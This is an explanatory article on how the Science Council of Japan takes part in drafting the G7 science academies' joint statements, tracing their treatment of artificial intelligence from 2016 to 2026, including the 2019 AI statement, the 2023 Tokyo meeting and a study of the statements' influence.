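# The Science Council of Japan and the G7 science academies' joint statements on artificial intelligence

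## How the G7 academies advise the summit, and how the Science Council of Japan takes part

Each spring, in the weeks before the G7 summit, the national science academies of the G7 countries send their governments short joint statements advising them on matters such as climate change, infectious disease or artificial intelligence. The academies agree on the texts at a yearly meeting, the G-Science Academies' Meeting, or S7. Japan's member is the Science Council of Japan (SCJ), which represents the country's scientists at home and abroad. It joined S7 statements on artificial intelligence in 2019 and 2024, and one on advanced technologies and data security in 2025.

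The S7 dates from 2005. *G-Science Academies meetings*, a running history of the series by the Science Council of Japan (SCJ), lists its regular members as the SCJ, the Royal Society of Canada, the French Académie des sciences, the German Leopoldina, Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Britain's Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences. Other academies have often taken part. Russia belonged to the group, then called the G8, until 2014, academies from thirteen countries came to a meeting in Tokyo in 2008, and in 2013 the academies met in India although Britain held the presidency. The SCJ's *Joint Statements* lists S7 texts for every year from 2005 to 2025 except 2014.

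A joint statement is a set of non-binding recommendations, and no government undertakes to follow or even answer it. In their preface to the InterAcademy Partnership's *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024), Margaret Hamburg and Stephanie Burton count the academies as one of several groups that advise the summits, alongside economic bodies, civil society, companies and international institutions. Governments partly determine what the academies advise on. According to the Leopoldina's *G7 Policy Advice*, the academies write on topics from the summit's agenda, and in 2022 the German government gave the Leopoldina its mandate to lead the work.

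Not all seven academies sign every statement. The SCJ lists three statements for 2025, but the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025) mentions the Royal Society as a signatory of only two. The other is on migration.

### The Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan (SCJ) began work in January 1949 under the jurisdiction of the prime minister. In 2001 it was placed under the minister for internal affairs, and in April 2005, a few weeks before the first S7 statements, it moved to the Cabinet Office. Its 2025 brochure describes it as a "special organization" that works independently under the prime minister's jurisdiction. It was both a state body, whose members the prime minister formally appointed, and the scientists' own representative. A law passed in June 2025 set October 2026 as the date for it to become a separate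 corporation.

Throughout the period covered here, the SCJ had 210 members and about 2,000 associate members, representing about 910,000 scientists. Members served six-year terms, and half the seats came up for renewal every three years. From 2005, sitting members nominated their own successors. The Japan Academy, an older honorific body, was part of the SCJ until 1956 and takes no part in the S7 procedure.

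The SCJ covers all disciplines in three sections: the humanities and social sciences, the life sciences, and the physical sciences with engineering. In Britain, the Royal Society and the British Academy divide these disciplines between them. The Japanese arrangement is useful for a subject like artificial intelligence because the SCJ can look for a computer scientist, a lawyer and a philosopher among its own members.

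### From first draft to prime minister

The academy of the country that holds the G7 presidency, known as the host academy, picks the themes and leads the drafting. Mitsuishi Mamoru, president of the Science Council of Japan (SCJ), explained this division of work at a press conference in May 2026, according to the SCJ secretariat's summary, *５月２９日幹事会及び記者会見の御報告* (2026). In 2026 the French academy led the work on large satellite constellations, the Arctic and brain health. The host circulates a first draft of each text in winter or early spring, and the other academies comment on it.

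The G-Science subcommittee, a small group under the SCJ's international committee, does this work in Japan. The rules for the 2020–2023 term, in the Science Council of Japan's *国際委員会運営要綱* (2005) as later amended, say that it consists of the president, the vice-president for international affairs and "a few" members or associate members. These members change with the themes. In 2026 there was one specialist for each text: Nitta Kumi of the Japanese space agency for satellites, Enomoto Hiroyuki of the National Institute of Polar Research for the Arctic, and the psychiatrist Ozaki Norio for brain health. Only these three, the president, the vice-president and secretariat staff attended the subcommittee's meeting that February.

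The subcommittee publishes minutes, usually about a page long. The Science Council of Japan's *第１回国際委員会Ｇサイエンス学術分科会 議事要旨* (2018) records little more than that three members met for an hour on 1 February 2018, chose a chair, discussed changes to the first draft, and decided to send a vice-president and two associate members to the drafters' meeting.

In January 2021, members asked how far one specialist could speak for the whole SCJ, according to the Science Council of Japan's *第１回国際委員会Ｇサイエンス学術会議分科会 議事要旨* (2021). They agreed to leave the negotiation to the person in charge of each theme, who would consult the others or ask for extra members when needed. This places a lot of trust in one person, but it is hard to see how else a body of 210 could negotiate a short text in a few weeks.

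According to the minutes of 25 March 2022, ten members attended online. For each of four themes, the member in charge presented the draft and the comments on it, and the others suggested additions and discussed what stance to take at the drafting meeting. Five delegates were to attend that meeting in early April, and a second draft was due beforehand for comment by email. The president and a vice-president were to attend the closing event in Berlin at the end of May. The Leopoldina's *Science academies prepare statements for the G7 summit in June* (2022) confirms the drafting meeting, which took place in Halle.

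The drafts could still change at this stage. The Science Council of Japan's *第２回国際委員会Ｇサイエンス学術会議分科会 議事要旨* (2022) lists the working titles of all four statements, and all of them differ from the titles the academies published two months later. "Ocean and Cryosphere: Towards International Stewardship" became "Ocean and Cryosphere: The Need for Urgent International Action", and the title of the decarbonisation statement gained a similar call for urgency. The minutes predate these changes, so they don't show whether the Japanese delegates pushed for them, accepted them or resisted them.

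The schedule had changed by 2024. When the subcommittee held its first meeting of the new term, on 8 February, it had not yet elected a chair. Japan had already sent comments on the first draft, and the second draft had arrived, so members could report which comments the host had accepted. The chair, Hibiya Junko, reserved the right to adjust further comments for overall balance, according to the Science Council of Japan's *26期 第１回国際委員会Ｇサイエンス学術会議分科会 議事要旨* (2024).

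The meeting of 13 February 2026 was only the third of the term, or one for each year's statements. Members again reviewed which comments had been accepted or rejected and considered whether to send more. They also discussed how to gather opinions within the SCJ and how to follow up, so they may have found the existing arrangement inadequate.

None of these minutes give the content of Japan's comments. The Science Council of Japan's *国際委員会 Ｇサイエンス学術会議分科会（26期・第３回）議事要旨* (2026) is typical. It records that members explained which comments the host had taken up, but it does not include the wording, the number of points accepted and rejected, any reasons, or any record of disagreement. Readers therefore cannot use the minutes to trace a sentence in a finished statement to Japan. Mitsuishi said in May 2026 that the three specialists had contributed greatly to that year's texts, which may well be true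 but cannot be checked from the minutes.

Once the delegates have agreed on the text, the president signs for the SCJ, and the SCJ publishes a Japanese version labelled *kariyaku*, "provisional translation". The SCJ has done this from the start. The label appears at the top of the Science Council of Japan's *アフリカ開発のための科学技術に関する各国学術会議の共同声明* (2005), the Japanese text of a statement on science for African development.

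The president then takes the statements to the prime minister. The Science Council of Japan's *President's Comments* (2005) shows that in 2005 this happened on the day of publication. *G-Science Academies Joint Statements 2016*, a set of press briefing slides by Onishi and Hanaki (2016), still described simultaneous delivery to the leaders of each country. In recent years the Japanese handover has moved closer to the summit, from a month before it in 2015 to fifteen days in 2017, eight days in 2018 and three days in 2025. In 2026 President Macron received the statements at the Élysée straight after the academies' meeting in May, while Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae received them on 12 June. Three days is little time for a text to change what officials have prepared for the leaders, so any influence on the Japanese position would have to come earlier and by other routes.

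According to the Science Council of Japan's *６月２６日幹事会及び記者会見の御報告* (2026), Prime Minister Takaichi replied that all the themes were important, spoke of closer ties between government and the academic world, and hoped the SCJ would help solve such problems. The account mentions no commitment on any recommendation.

The joint statements carry the authority of seven academies, but within Japan they have not gone through the process by which the SCJ normally forms a view. For the SCJ's own recommendations, a committee comments on outlines and arranges review of the drafts. The S7 minutes mention no such step. The Science Council of Japan's *日本学術会議活動報告* (2024), the annual report for the year in which the academies issued six S7 statements, lists "none" for the G-Science subcommittee's formal expressions of opinion.

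### Other academy networks

The SCJ belongs to 42 international scientific bodies, most of them unions for single disciplines such as astronomy or soil science. A few broader networks overlap with the S7 in membership or purpose, but only some of these are relevant to the S7's statements.

The group closest to the S7 is the SSH7, which brings together the G7 countries' academies for the social sciences and humanities. The British Academy convened it as an online forum in 2021, when Britain held the G7 presidency, and its members wrote five statements on recovery from the Covid-19 pandemic. The SCJ, which has a section for the social sciences and humanities, lists these among its own joint statements. In 2024 the Italian hosts held a single meeting of the S7 and the SSH7, which produced six statements, including one on artificial intelligence. The usual number in recent years had been three.

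The S20 advises the G20 as the S7 advises the G7. It started in 2017 and adds the academies of countries such as Brazil, China, India and South Africa. The SCJ helps draw up its yearly statement, which goes to the leader or science minister of the country hosting the G20. The two series run separately, although they share members and often subjects. For example, the S20 issued its own text on artificial intelligence in July 2024, three months after the S7's. The two groups also have some contact. While preparing the S7 meeting that Japan hosted in 2023, SCJ members discussed how to involve the academy then chairing the S20, according to the Science Council of Japan's *第２回国際委員会Ｇサイエンス学術会議2023対応分科会 議事要旨* (2022).

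The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) is a worldwide network of about 150 academies of science, medicine and engineering. The SCJ dates its membership from 1996 and pays no dues. It sends members to the working groups that draft the IAP's statements and circulates the drafts to a subcommittee in Japan for comment, much as it does with S7 texts. In July 2025 the SCJ's Young Academy, for researchers under 45, joined the IAP as a young affiliate. The IAP does not help write S7 statements. Its connection with them is the 2024 study comparing their themes with those of the leaders' declarations.

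The International Science Council (ISC) brings together scientific unions, academies and research councils across the natural and social sciences. The SCJ has been a member since 2018, when the ISC replaced two older councils. According to the SCJ's 2024 annual report, two Japanese scientists had held leadership positions in the ISC since October 2021 and sat in on the SCJ's discussions of ISC business. The ISC is not part of the S7, though its president, Peter Gluckman, spoke by invitation at the 2023 meeting.

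The SCJ has also set up an International Advisory Board with the heads of the British, French, German and US academies, four of its six S7 partners. At a meeting in Kyoto in October 2025, they agreed that academies should give society options and evidence rather than a single right answer, and should give advice faster without lowering its quality. The SCJ's *日本学術会議の活動状況について* (2026) mentions a proposal to the French hosts for a similar exchange at the 2026 S7 meeting.

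The SCJ plays a more central role in Asia. It proposed the Science Council of Asia, founded in 2000, and has run its secretariat ever since. The Asian council has 31 member organisations from 18 countries and regions. It holds a conference every year, and the SCJ helps pay for expenses such as invited speakers. The 2025 conference, in Pakistan, covered food security, sustainability and biodiversity. The SCJ has also belonged to an association of Asian social science research councils since 1989 and to the Association of Academies and Societies of Sciences in Asia, the IAP's regional network, since 2014.

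Japan is the only Asian country in the G7, but the minutes of the SCJ's G-Science subcommittee from 2018 to 2026 do not mention consulting other Asian academies about a draft. The SCJ's rules assign Asian affairs and the S7 to different subcommittees.

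## From digital technology to the first statement on AI, 2016 to 2019

The S7 came to artificial intelligence through brain research. In February 2016 the SCJ hosted the academies' meeting in Tokyo, which covered brain science, disaster resilience and the training of future scientists. Seven guest academies, including those of Brazil, India and South Korea, joined the regular members. According to Onishi and Hanaki, the brain statement recommended that governments support basic research across borders, set up global programmes against brain disorders, and combine neuroscience with the social and behavioural sciences to improve education. It also recommended that they promote "theoretical modeling of the brain and the development of brain-based artificial intelligence".

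The academies present AI here as a benefit of brain research, which they urge governments to fund. None of the four recommendations deals with AI's effects on jobs, privacy or war. Three years later, the academies attributed AI's rapid progress to better algorithms, more data and more processing power, without mentioning neuroscience.

In 2018, under the Canadian presidency, the academies turned to digital technology's effects on society. Their Ottawa statement, "Realizing our digital future", covers machine learning, social media, cybersecurity and internet access. In the Science Council of Japan's translation, the academies object to black-box algorithms that score individuals' risk, shortlist job applicants, set online prices or select what social media users see. They want developers to make machine-learning methods open to public scrutiny and understandable to people without special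 training.

The academies thought the effect on work would depend on the direction of innovation and on how workers, employers and policymakers responded. They wanted the gains to be shared through shorter or more flexible hours, higher pay and better conditions for workers, and through taxes that direct part of the benefit to social needs. They also wanted governments to prevent private monopolies in the digital economy. On ethics, they wrote that being able to do something does not mean one should, and gave weaponised AI as an example.

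The Science Council of Japan chose three delegates for the drafters' meeting on this text, but their names are not in its minutes. The G7 leaders adopted a common vision for AI at Charlevoix in June 2018, and the academies issued a statement devoted to AI the following year.

### The 2019 statement

The French Académie des sciences hosted the S7 in 2019. The themes were science and trust, citizen science in the internet era, and AI. All seven regular members signed the statement on AI, the five-page *Artificial intelligence and society*.

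The academies define AI as methods and technologies for "making computers or other devices function intelligently", but the definition leaves "intelligently" unexplained. They add that AI is "basically a collection of algorithms operating on (usually big) data". This describes machine learning well, the part of AI that extracts useful information from complex data, but it fits older kinds of AI poorly, since many of those relied on rules that people wrote by hand. The academies' examples of success are all specialised tasks, such as recognising speech, classifying images, detecting faults, translating and answering questions.

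Eight recommendations follow, which policymakers should "encourage" and scientists should "commit to":

- Careful stewardship should help society share the benefits of AI, with close attention to employment.
- AI systems and data should be trustworthy. This requires measures on data quality, bias and traceability, and wider access to data without exposing personal information.
- Systems and data should be safe and secure. Where human vulnerability is involved, systems may have to be provably correct.
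- Researchers should work on explainable AI. People affected by an important decision that an AI system suggests should get enough information and be able to challenge it, for example by refusing a treatment or lodging an appeal.
- Research should draw on many fields, including the humanities, ethics, economics and medicine.
- Citizens should be "AI-ready", with the help of education, information and a dialogue that demystifies the field.
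- Governments should promote public debate on military uses, and the relevant UN body should consider international undertakings to limit the risks of autonomous weapons.
- Public research and the private sector should exchange staff and cooperate, especially in collecting data on a large scale.

The academies expect AI to destroy some jobs, create others and change many more, but they stress that forecasts differ widely on how fast this will happen and how many tasks machines will take over. Technology raises productivity and wealth in the long run, but the gains can take years to arrive, and some people and places lose out in the meantime. Researchers can study the threat to existing jobs more easily than they can predict new ones, which depend partly on policies that governments have not yet chosen. The academies see this as a reason for more research and for education at all ages, with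 a school curriculum that includes the arts and humanities as well as computing.

This is vaguer than the Ottawa text. The academies refer to it and repeat its call for fair access, but they leave out its proposals on pay, working hours and taxes. They also drop its warning about monopolies and recommend closer cooperation with companies. The two positions are compatible, but the 2019 text contains little on how to share the gains.

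The academies want records of what data mean, where they came from and how people have processed them. AI techniques could help to produce these records. Without them, users cannot judge the quality of a dataset or combine it safely with another. The academies also want rules to govern access to confidential data by banks, insurers and prospective employers, and they say open-source projects should have data policies just as large companies do.

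The passage on bias uses the legal term "disparate impact" for unintended discrimination in which a personal attribute such as ethnicity, gender or age has "a direct effect" on an algorithm's decision. In American law, where the term comes from, it usually has a wider meaning and covers rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. A bank could remove any direct effect by deleting ethnicity from its data, but its algorithm could still treat groups differently because postcodes or schools correlate with ethnicity. The academies' aim that AI should not produce undesirable disparities in decisions that deeply affect people's lives therefore requires the wider definition.

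The academies treat explainability more carefully. They observe that deep learning is among the most successful methods but also among the hardest to explain, and that different methods allow different kinds of explanation. They want developers to state the trade-off between performance and explainability openly, describe the limits of their algorithms, and keep working on models that people can understand better. In medicine, they consider a diagnosis without an explanation "unlikely to be acceptable". This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it, and doctors do prescribe some drugs that trials have shown to help even though nobody fully understands how they work. The academies also do not discuss how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a more explainable system, although the trade-off would force hospitals to make that choice.

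Some systems keep learning from new data while in use. The academies warn that such a system "can drift away from its initial state in an undesired fashion", for example in how it treats gender and race. They give no example of this happening, but three years earlier, in 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users led it to post racist messages. The academies recommend monitoring what these systems produce. Continued learning also makes the recommendation of provably correct systems harder to carry out, because a proof that covers a system at release may no longer apply once the system has changed.

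Medicine is the first of three fields that the academies examine more closely. They see AI as an aid to doctors, and hope it will search the research literature, find weak correlations in large datasets, analyse images and help clinicians diagnose patients or choose treatments. Designers would have to work out how the system and its users divide the work, what kind of explanation each situation needs, and whether the system performs well for different groups of patients.

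In the section on weapons, the academies discuss systems that select and attack targets with significant autonomy. These might start an arms race, make it easier to go to war, or serve oppressors and terrorists. The academies report that some organisations want a ban like those on chemical and biological weapons, and point out that a ban would need precise definitions of "weapons" and "autonomy". They do not endorse one. Until a ban exists, they want every weapon system to comply with international humanitarian law and to fit into a chain of command in which specific people remain legally accountable.

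Robots raise a physical safety problem because they now share space with people, rather than working only in closed-off areas of factories. The academies therefore call for software certification and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They add that expectations "often over estimate the pace of technological change", and that "fantasy narratives" shape the public's picture of robots and AI more than evidence does.

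The remark about pace comes in the section on robots, where it was reasonable. As a view of AI in general, it would have been a poor guide to the next few years, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The 2019 statement does not cover systems that write essays or make pictures on request, or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable systems.

### Who worked on it for Japan

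The G-Science subcommittee met on 7 February 2019, with eight members attending, one of them by Skype. According to the minutes of the Science Council of Japan (SCJ), in an hour and a half they discussed the first draft of the statements and agreed to send the SCJ's views to the hosts. The SCJ's annual report lists no other meeting of the subcommittee that year.

The minutes give only surnames. The Tsujii they list was Tsujii Jun'ichi, a computer scientist who headed the Artificial Intelligence Research Center at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The overview volume of the Science Council of Japan's annual report lists him, with this post, as one of four delegates to the Paris meeting of 24 to 26 March. The others were Takeuchi Kazuhiko, the vice-president for international affairs, Iwasaki Wataru of the University of Tokyo and Shimpuku Yoko of Kyoto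 University.

Tsujii almost certainly handled the AI text, although the SCJ never states this outright in its accounts. According to the SCJ's transcript of its April general assembly, *第 178 回総会速記録* (2019), Takeuchi reported that specialists in each of the three fields had gone with him and helped put the statements together. When the statements reached the prime minister in August, Iwasaki presented the one on science and trust and Shimpuku the one on citizen science, according to the Global Young Academy's *GYA members Wataru Iwasaki and Yoko Shimpuku present G7 Academies Statement* (2019). The remaining statement was on AI, and Tsujii was the only AI researcher in the delegation.

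The discussion in Paris was heated, and the academies reached final agreement only after the meeting. The SCJ's annual report does not specify which of the three texts they disagreed on, or what the disagreement was about. In his account to the assembly, Takeuchi dwelt on the delegates' ages. Iwasaki and Shimpuku belonged to the Young Academy of Japan, and he recalled with some pleasure that the other academies, which had sent people nearer his own age, seemed embarrassed when he pointed this out. The Global Young Academy (2019), an international body for early-career researchers, confirms that young scientists did not regularly attend these meetings. It credits the two with enlivening the discussion of young scientists' careers but does not connect them with the AI text.

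Tsujii's contribution is a matter of guesswork. Two weeks after the subcommittee met, his lecture slides, *Real-world AI* (Tsujii, 2019), presented AI that can explain itself and work with people as one of his main interests. His centre also existed partly to pass research on to companies. Both subjects appear in the recommendations, but explainability was already in the Ottawa statement, which predates the first appearance of Tsujii's name in the subcommittee's minutes. Most people who wrote about AI policy in 2019 were also asking for it. The overlap therefore shows little more than that Tsujii would have been comfortable with the text.

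The SCJ's long-standing opposition to military research does not appear to have shaped the academies' position on autonomous weapons. The SCJ had reaffirmed that opposition in 2017, and in 2019 a separate subcommittee was studying how universities had responded. The S7 minutes contain no reference to that work, and the academies' position is milder than one would expect if the SCJ had pressed its domestic view.

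### The Japanese version and the "AI-Ready Society"

The Science Council of Japan's provisional translation is firmer than the English in several places. In the English, policymakers should "encourage" the recommendations, while in the Japanese, policymakers and scientists should carry them out together. On autonomous weapons, the UN body should *consider* international undertakings in the English but move them forward in the Japanese. The heading "Autonomous weapons" becomes *robotto heiki*, "robot weapons", which is easier to picture but less exact, since a weapon can choose its own targets without resembling a robot. A minister who read only the Japanese would therefore have received slightly stronger advice than one who read the English. Nothing suggests that the SCJ intended this, and translators often strengthen a hedged sentence by making it read well.

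The call for "AI-ready" citizens seems the most likely Japanese contribution. On 29 March 2019, three days after the Paris meeting, the Japanese government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which call for an "AI-Ready Society". The document starts from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Its seven principles cover human-centredness, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation.

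The two texts use the phrase "AI-Ready Society" differently. The government wanted to prepare the whole country for AI, including its people, social systems, industries, ways of innovating and governance. The academies recommended that citizens understand AI well enough to use it and discuss it sensibly. This corresponds to the government's principle on education and literacy, but covers only a small part of what the government meant by the phrase. The academies' eight recommendations also omit fair competition, which is a separate principle in the government's list.

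The SCJ's translation is also weak evidence against a deliberate echo of Japanese government policy. It turns "Citizens need to be AI-ready" into a call to raise the public's *juyōsei*, or receptivity, to AI, with "AI-Readiness" in brackets. Receptivity is closer to willingness to accept AI than to the knowledge the English text is about. If the Japanese delegates had inserted the phrase to match their government's policy, the SCJ would probably have used the government's own Japanese wording, though the translator may not have known where the phrase came from. None of the SCJ's published accounts identifies who proposed the phrase, so the similarity cannot support a claim of influence in either direction.

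### Delivery to the prime minister

The academies published the statements in May 2019. The SCJ presented them at a press conference on 25 July, where Shimpuku sat alongside the president, Yamagiwa Juichi, and two vice-presidents, according to a Young Academy activity report (Science Council of Japan, 2019). On 8 August, Yamagiwa handed them to Prime Minister Abe Shinzo in the presence of Hirai Takuya, the minister for science and technology policy. The G7 summit in Biarritz opened sixteen days later.

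The published accounts of the handover do not mention Tsujii or describe any discussion of AI. The Global Young Academy summarises the advice given that day as starting science education earlier, widening funding schemes for science and technology, and using science in human-centred ways.

In October, Takeuchi told the SCJ's assembly that the G7 had used the statements effectively in its discussions, but the Science Council of Japan's transcript contains no example. He was much more specific about the S20, which the SCJ had also hosted that year. The Science Council of Japan's *Science 20（S20）Japan 2019* (2019) gives its theme as the oceans, with special attention to climate change and plastic waste. Takeuchi had presented the S20's conclusions in person to the G20 energy and environment ministers at Karuizawa in June. He named no comparable meeting for the AI statement, and no passage in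 a G7 document that drew on it.

Tsujii returned to Paris that October for a forum that prepared the Global Partnership on AI, a project agreed at the G7 summit. He attended a dinner there with President Macron, according to *Prof Tsujii attends dinner with Presdent Macron at Global Forum on AI* (2019) by NaCTeM, a British text-mining centre. NaCTeM introduced him as its scientific adviser and did not mention the SCJ or the academies' statement.

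## The Tokyo meeting of 2023 and the question of influence

After 2019 the academies did not devote another statement to AI until 2024, but they wrote about data. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's list of their texts, one of the four S7 statements of 2020 covered digital health and the "learning health system", a health service that keeps using data from past treatment to improve later treatment. In 2021 one of the three S7 texts covered the governance, systems and skills that countries need to use data in an international health emergency. The 2022 statements covered animal-borne disease and drug resistance, decarbonisation, the ocean, and antiviral drugs.

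### Preparing to host

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. According to the minutes of the Science Council of Japan (SCJ), Takamura Yukari, who chaired the G-Science subcommittee, told its members in January 2021 that the SCJ planned to host the 2023 S7 and asked for their help. She announced this while explaining how the SCJ meant to strengthen its international work. The SCJ was then under pressure to reform, and three months earlier Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide had declined to appoint six of its nominees.

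A special subcommittee of five began planning on 9 May 2022. It elected Takamura as chair, and she chose Kajita Takaaki, the SCJ's president and a Nobel laureate in physics, as her deputy. The members agreed to keep the meetings and papers private but to publish minutes. One member asked how much the other academies would take part in choosing the themes. Takamura and the secretariat replied that the host decides in principle but could consult the others on a rough draft.

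Takamura proposed choosing themes for their connection with the G7 summit and its ministerial meetings and for their continuity with earlier years. Climate change, disaster prevention, health, food crises, open science and the war in Ukraine appear in the Science Council of Japan's minutes of that first meeting. Members also discussed whether to aim for practical recommendations or something more symbolic, and how Japan could show leadership as chair. AI does not appear in the minutes, although the council did not publish the full list of candidate themes.

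The subcommittee discussed draft themes again in August and settled them on 21 September 2022. The Science Council of Japan's minutes list them as "climate change and responding to crises", "health", and "the ocean (including biodiversity)". At the same meeting, members set up a drafting group for each theme and agreed to invite India's academy, which was to host the S20 in 2023.

They found it harder to decide what to do about the SSH7, the academies for the social sciences and humanities. Members had raised the question at both earlier meetings. In September they agreed that any cooperation should take a form that all the G7 academies could accept, and put off further discussion until they had a draft. The minutes do not record which academies might have objected, or why. Only the seven regular academies signed the ageing statement, and the symposium had no speaker for the SSH7.

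The drafting groups had thirteen members: four for climate, four for the ocean and five for health. The Science Council of Japan (SCJ) often relies on a single specialist per theme. The climate and health groups first met on 4 and 7 November. By 19 January 2023, according to the SCJ's minutes, the health group was revising its draft in response to comments from other countries. The academies held their drafting meeting online on 7 and 8 February.

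The health group had narrowed its theme to ageing. The Science Council of Japan's *Ｇサイエンス学術会議 2023「ヘルス」執筆対応小分科会（25期）委員名簿* (2023) lists among its members the head of Japan's national centre for geriatrics, two other specialists from medicine and gerontology, a professor of architecture and a professor from a graduate school of humanities. This was a sensible mix for a text on how older people live, but it did not include a computer scientist or a roboticist.

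### The symposium and its three statements

The academies met in Tokyo on 7 March 2023 at a public symposium, which had room for 50 people in person and was broadcast on YouTube. The Science Council of Japan's *G-Science Academy(S7) 2023 International Symposium* (2023) lists a session on each of the three statements and a fourth on science and society. Narinder Kumar Mehra of India's academy and a representative of the Global Young Academy spoke in the fourth session.

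In the climate session, speakers discussed satellite observation, common data standards and the shortage of data from poorer countries. The health panel discussed incentives to provide care and how to share its burden fairly. The Science Council of Japan's summary of the four sessions does not mention AI.

The climate statement deals with "systemic risks", which spread from one part of society or the environment to others. The academies argued that the war in Ukraine, the pandemic and climate disasters had made these risks worse. According to the Royal Society's *Urgent need to address systemic risks* (2023), they asked governments to support national plans for reaching net zero, make data easier to obtain, combine scientific with indigenous knowledge, and redirect funds to the most vulnerable countries. For the ocean, they wanted more money for field surveys, stricter fishery rules and more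 protected areas, and noted that scientists had yet to describe more than 90% of marine life.

Of the three statements, only the one on ageing, the G7 science academies' *Delivering better health and well-being of older people through wisdom sharing* (2023), bears directly on AI policy, and it mentions AI just twice. The academies ask governments to support worldwide access to information technology, AI and robotics, for uses from drug discovery to care. In the next sentence they add: "Prevent the emergence of oligopolistic corporate structures." This revives a concern about concentrated private power that they raised in Ottawa in 2018 and dropped in 2019.

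The second mention is in a recommendation on housing and transport, where the academies call for smart houses and on-demand transport that use "trustworthy AI" and robotics, so that older people can live safely and make their own decisions. They do not define "trustworthy". In 2019 they had connected the word with data quality, bias and traceability, but here they did not refer to that text or apply it to a house that monitors a frail person all day.

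The academies were more careful about robots and digital services in health care. They said these should respond to older people's goals, rights and preferences, protect their dignity and privacy, and reduce the burden on care workers while leaving room for the human side of care. These principles are reasonable, but the academies did not discuss what happens when they conflict. A sensor that detects falls, for instance, makes a home safer but less private.

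AI was such a small part of the statement that other academies left it out of their summaries. The Leopoldina (2023) highlighted the call for more investment in the biology of ageing, and the National Academy of Sciences' *G-7 Science Academies Call for Actions to Improve Climate Change Decision-Making* mentioned only the well-being of older people.

The academies' representatives delivered all three statements to Prime Minister Kishida Fumio on the day of the symposium. They also explained the texts to Goto Shigeyuki, then the minister responsible for the SCJ, who was present. The summit was more than ten weeks away, so officials had far longer to use the advice than in most recent years.

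### ChatGPT and the Hiroshima summit

The SCJ settled its themes ten weeks before ChatGPT was released. The academies then delivered their advice, and the G7 leaders took up the technology ten weeks later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September 2022 | The SCJ's subcommittee approves the three themes |
| 4 and 7 November 2022 | The drafting groups on climate and health first meet |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
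| 7–8 February 2023 | The academies hold their drafting meeting |
| 7 March 2023 | The academies issue the statements and deliver them to Kishida |
| 10 April 2023 | Kishida meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Tokyo |
| 29–30 April 2023 | The G7's digital ministers discuss generative AI in Takasaki |
| 19–21 May 2023 | The leaders meet in Hiroshima and call for the Hiroshima AI Process |

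In their Hiroshima communiqué, the leaders asked ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. The group was to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI and hold its discussions by the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. This began the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of October, the G7 had published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

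The SCJ cannot fairly be blamed for failing to predict this in September 2022, but the drafts were still open to change during the three months between ChatGPT's release and the symposium. The academies had shown in 2020 that they could react quickly to events, when they issued a statement on cooperation against Covid-19 alongside three on other subjects. But the pandemic was already killing large numbers of people by then, whereas in early 2023 it was much less clear what scientists from seven countries could usefully agree on about chatbots.

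On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Cabinet Office published plans to change the SCJ's legal basis. Kajita wrote in the SCJ's annual report that the council then had to concentrate all its energy on responding. This may have made an extra statement less likely, but Kajita was explaining why the dispute over the six nominees remained unresolved and did not mention the S7's themes.

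The SCJ does not explain in its published accounts why it chose these three themes. The minutes contain the criteria and the result but no argument connecting them. The press handout of 22 February, the Science Council of Japan's *Gサイエンス学術会議 2023の開催について* (2023), lists the titles without reasons. Takamura, describing the SCJ's international work in the annual report, says only that the SCJ led the drafting. The themes do fit the criteria. The academies had written about the ocean and decarbonisation in 2022, and Japan has more experience with ageing than most countries. It is impossible to tell whether anybody unsuccessfully proposed AI.

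Once the G7 leaders had taken up AI, the SCJ could have responded with a short message instead of a full joint statement, as it did on gender equality. On 16 June 2023, Kajita used the SCJ's position as chair of the S7 to welcome other groups' appeal to a coming meeting of G7 ministers. The message, *Toward achieving gender equality in academia and society* (Kajita, 2023), was two paragraphs long and carried only Kajita's name.

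### The InterAcademy Partnership's study of influence

The missing AI statement in 2023 was part of a longer pattern, according to a November 2024 study by the InterAcademy Partnership. Ben Bleasdale, who runs the consultancy CultureBase, compared 46 texts by the academies with 76 by the leaders of the G7, G8 and G20, all from 2013 to 2023. He found 42 themes in the academies' texts, ranging from biodiversity to researchers' careers. For each year, he recorded whether each side had given a theme a major mention (such as a headline topic or the focus of recommendations), a minor mention (such as an illustrative example) or none.

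Bleasdale sorted the results into four patterns:

- Both sides deal with a theme over the same period, as with climate change.
- The academies come first. His examples include neglected tropical diseases.
- The academies raise a theme and the governments hardly respond. Neuroscience, a theme of the 2016 Tokyo meeting, is one example.
- The governments come first or give the theme more attention, as with economic growth, intellectual property and AI.

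AI appears in the governments' texts in every year from 2016 and in the academies' from 2018. Bleasdale suggests this may be because governments reacted faster to public discussion or because the technology developed unusually quickly. He also suggests that the academies were responding to policymakers' interest in AI rather than creating it. Of the three emerging technologies he examined, only AI received substantial attention from governments. The academies mentioned robotics in three different years, including 2023, but governments did not address it in their texts.

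The leaders' Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, from June 2018, is the clearest example of governments moving first. In it, the leaders committed to "human-centric" AI, support for workers who need new skills, and respect for privacy. The academies' 2019 statement covered many of the same topics but went further on explainability and autonomous weapons.

It is less certain whether the academies or the governments first mentioned AI than which of them first devoted a statement to it. Bleasdale's sample includes the academies' 2016 call for brain-based AI, but his chart shows no mention of AI by the academies that year. If he had counted the call as a minor mention, the academies and governments would have first mentioned AI in the same year. He also combined the G7 with the G20 in almost all his comparisons, so the early government mentions of AI may come from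 the G20, which the S7 does not advise.

The same problem affects the cases where the academies seem to have led. The academies' statement on neglected tropical diseases came out in 2015, and the governments mentioned the subject prominently in 2015 and 2016. But the academies take their themes from the summit's agenda, so the German government's plans for the 2015 summit could explain both the statement and the governments' mentions.

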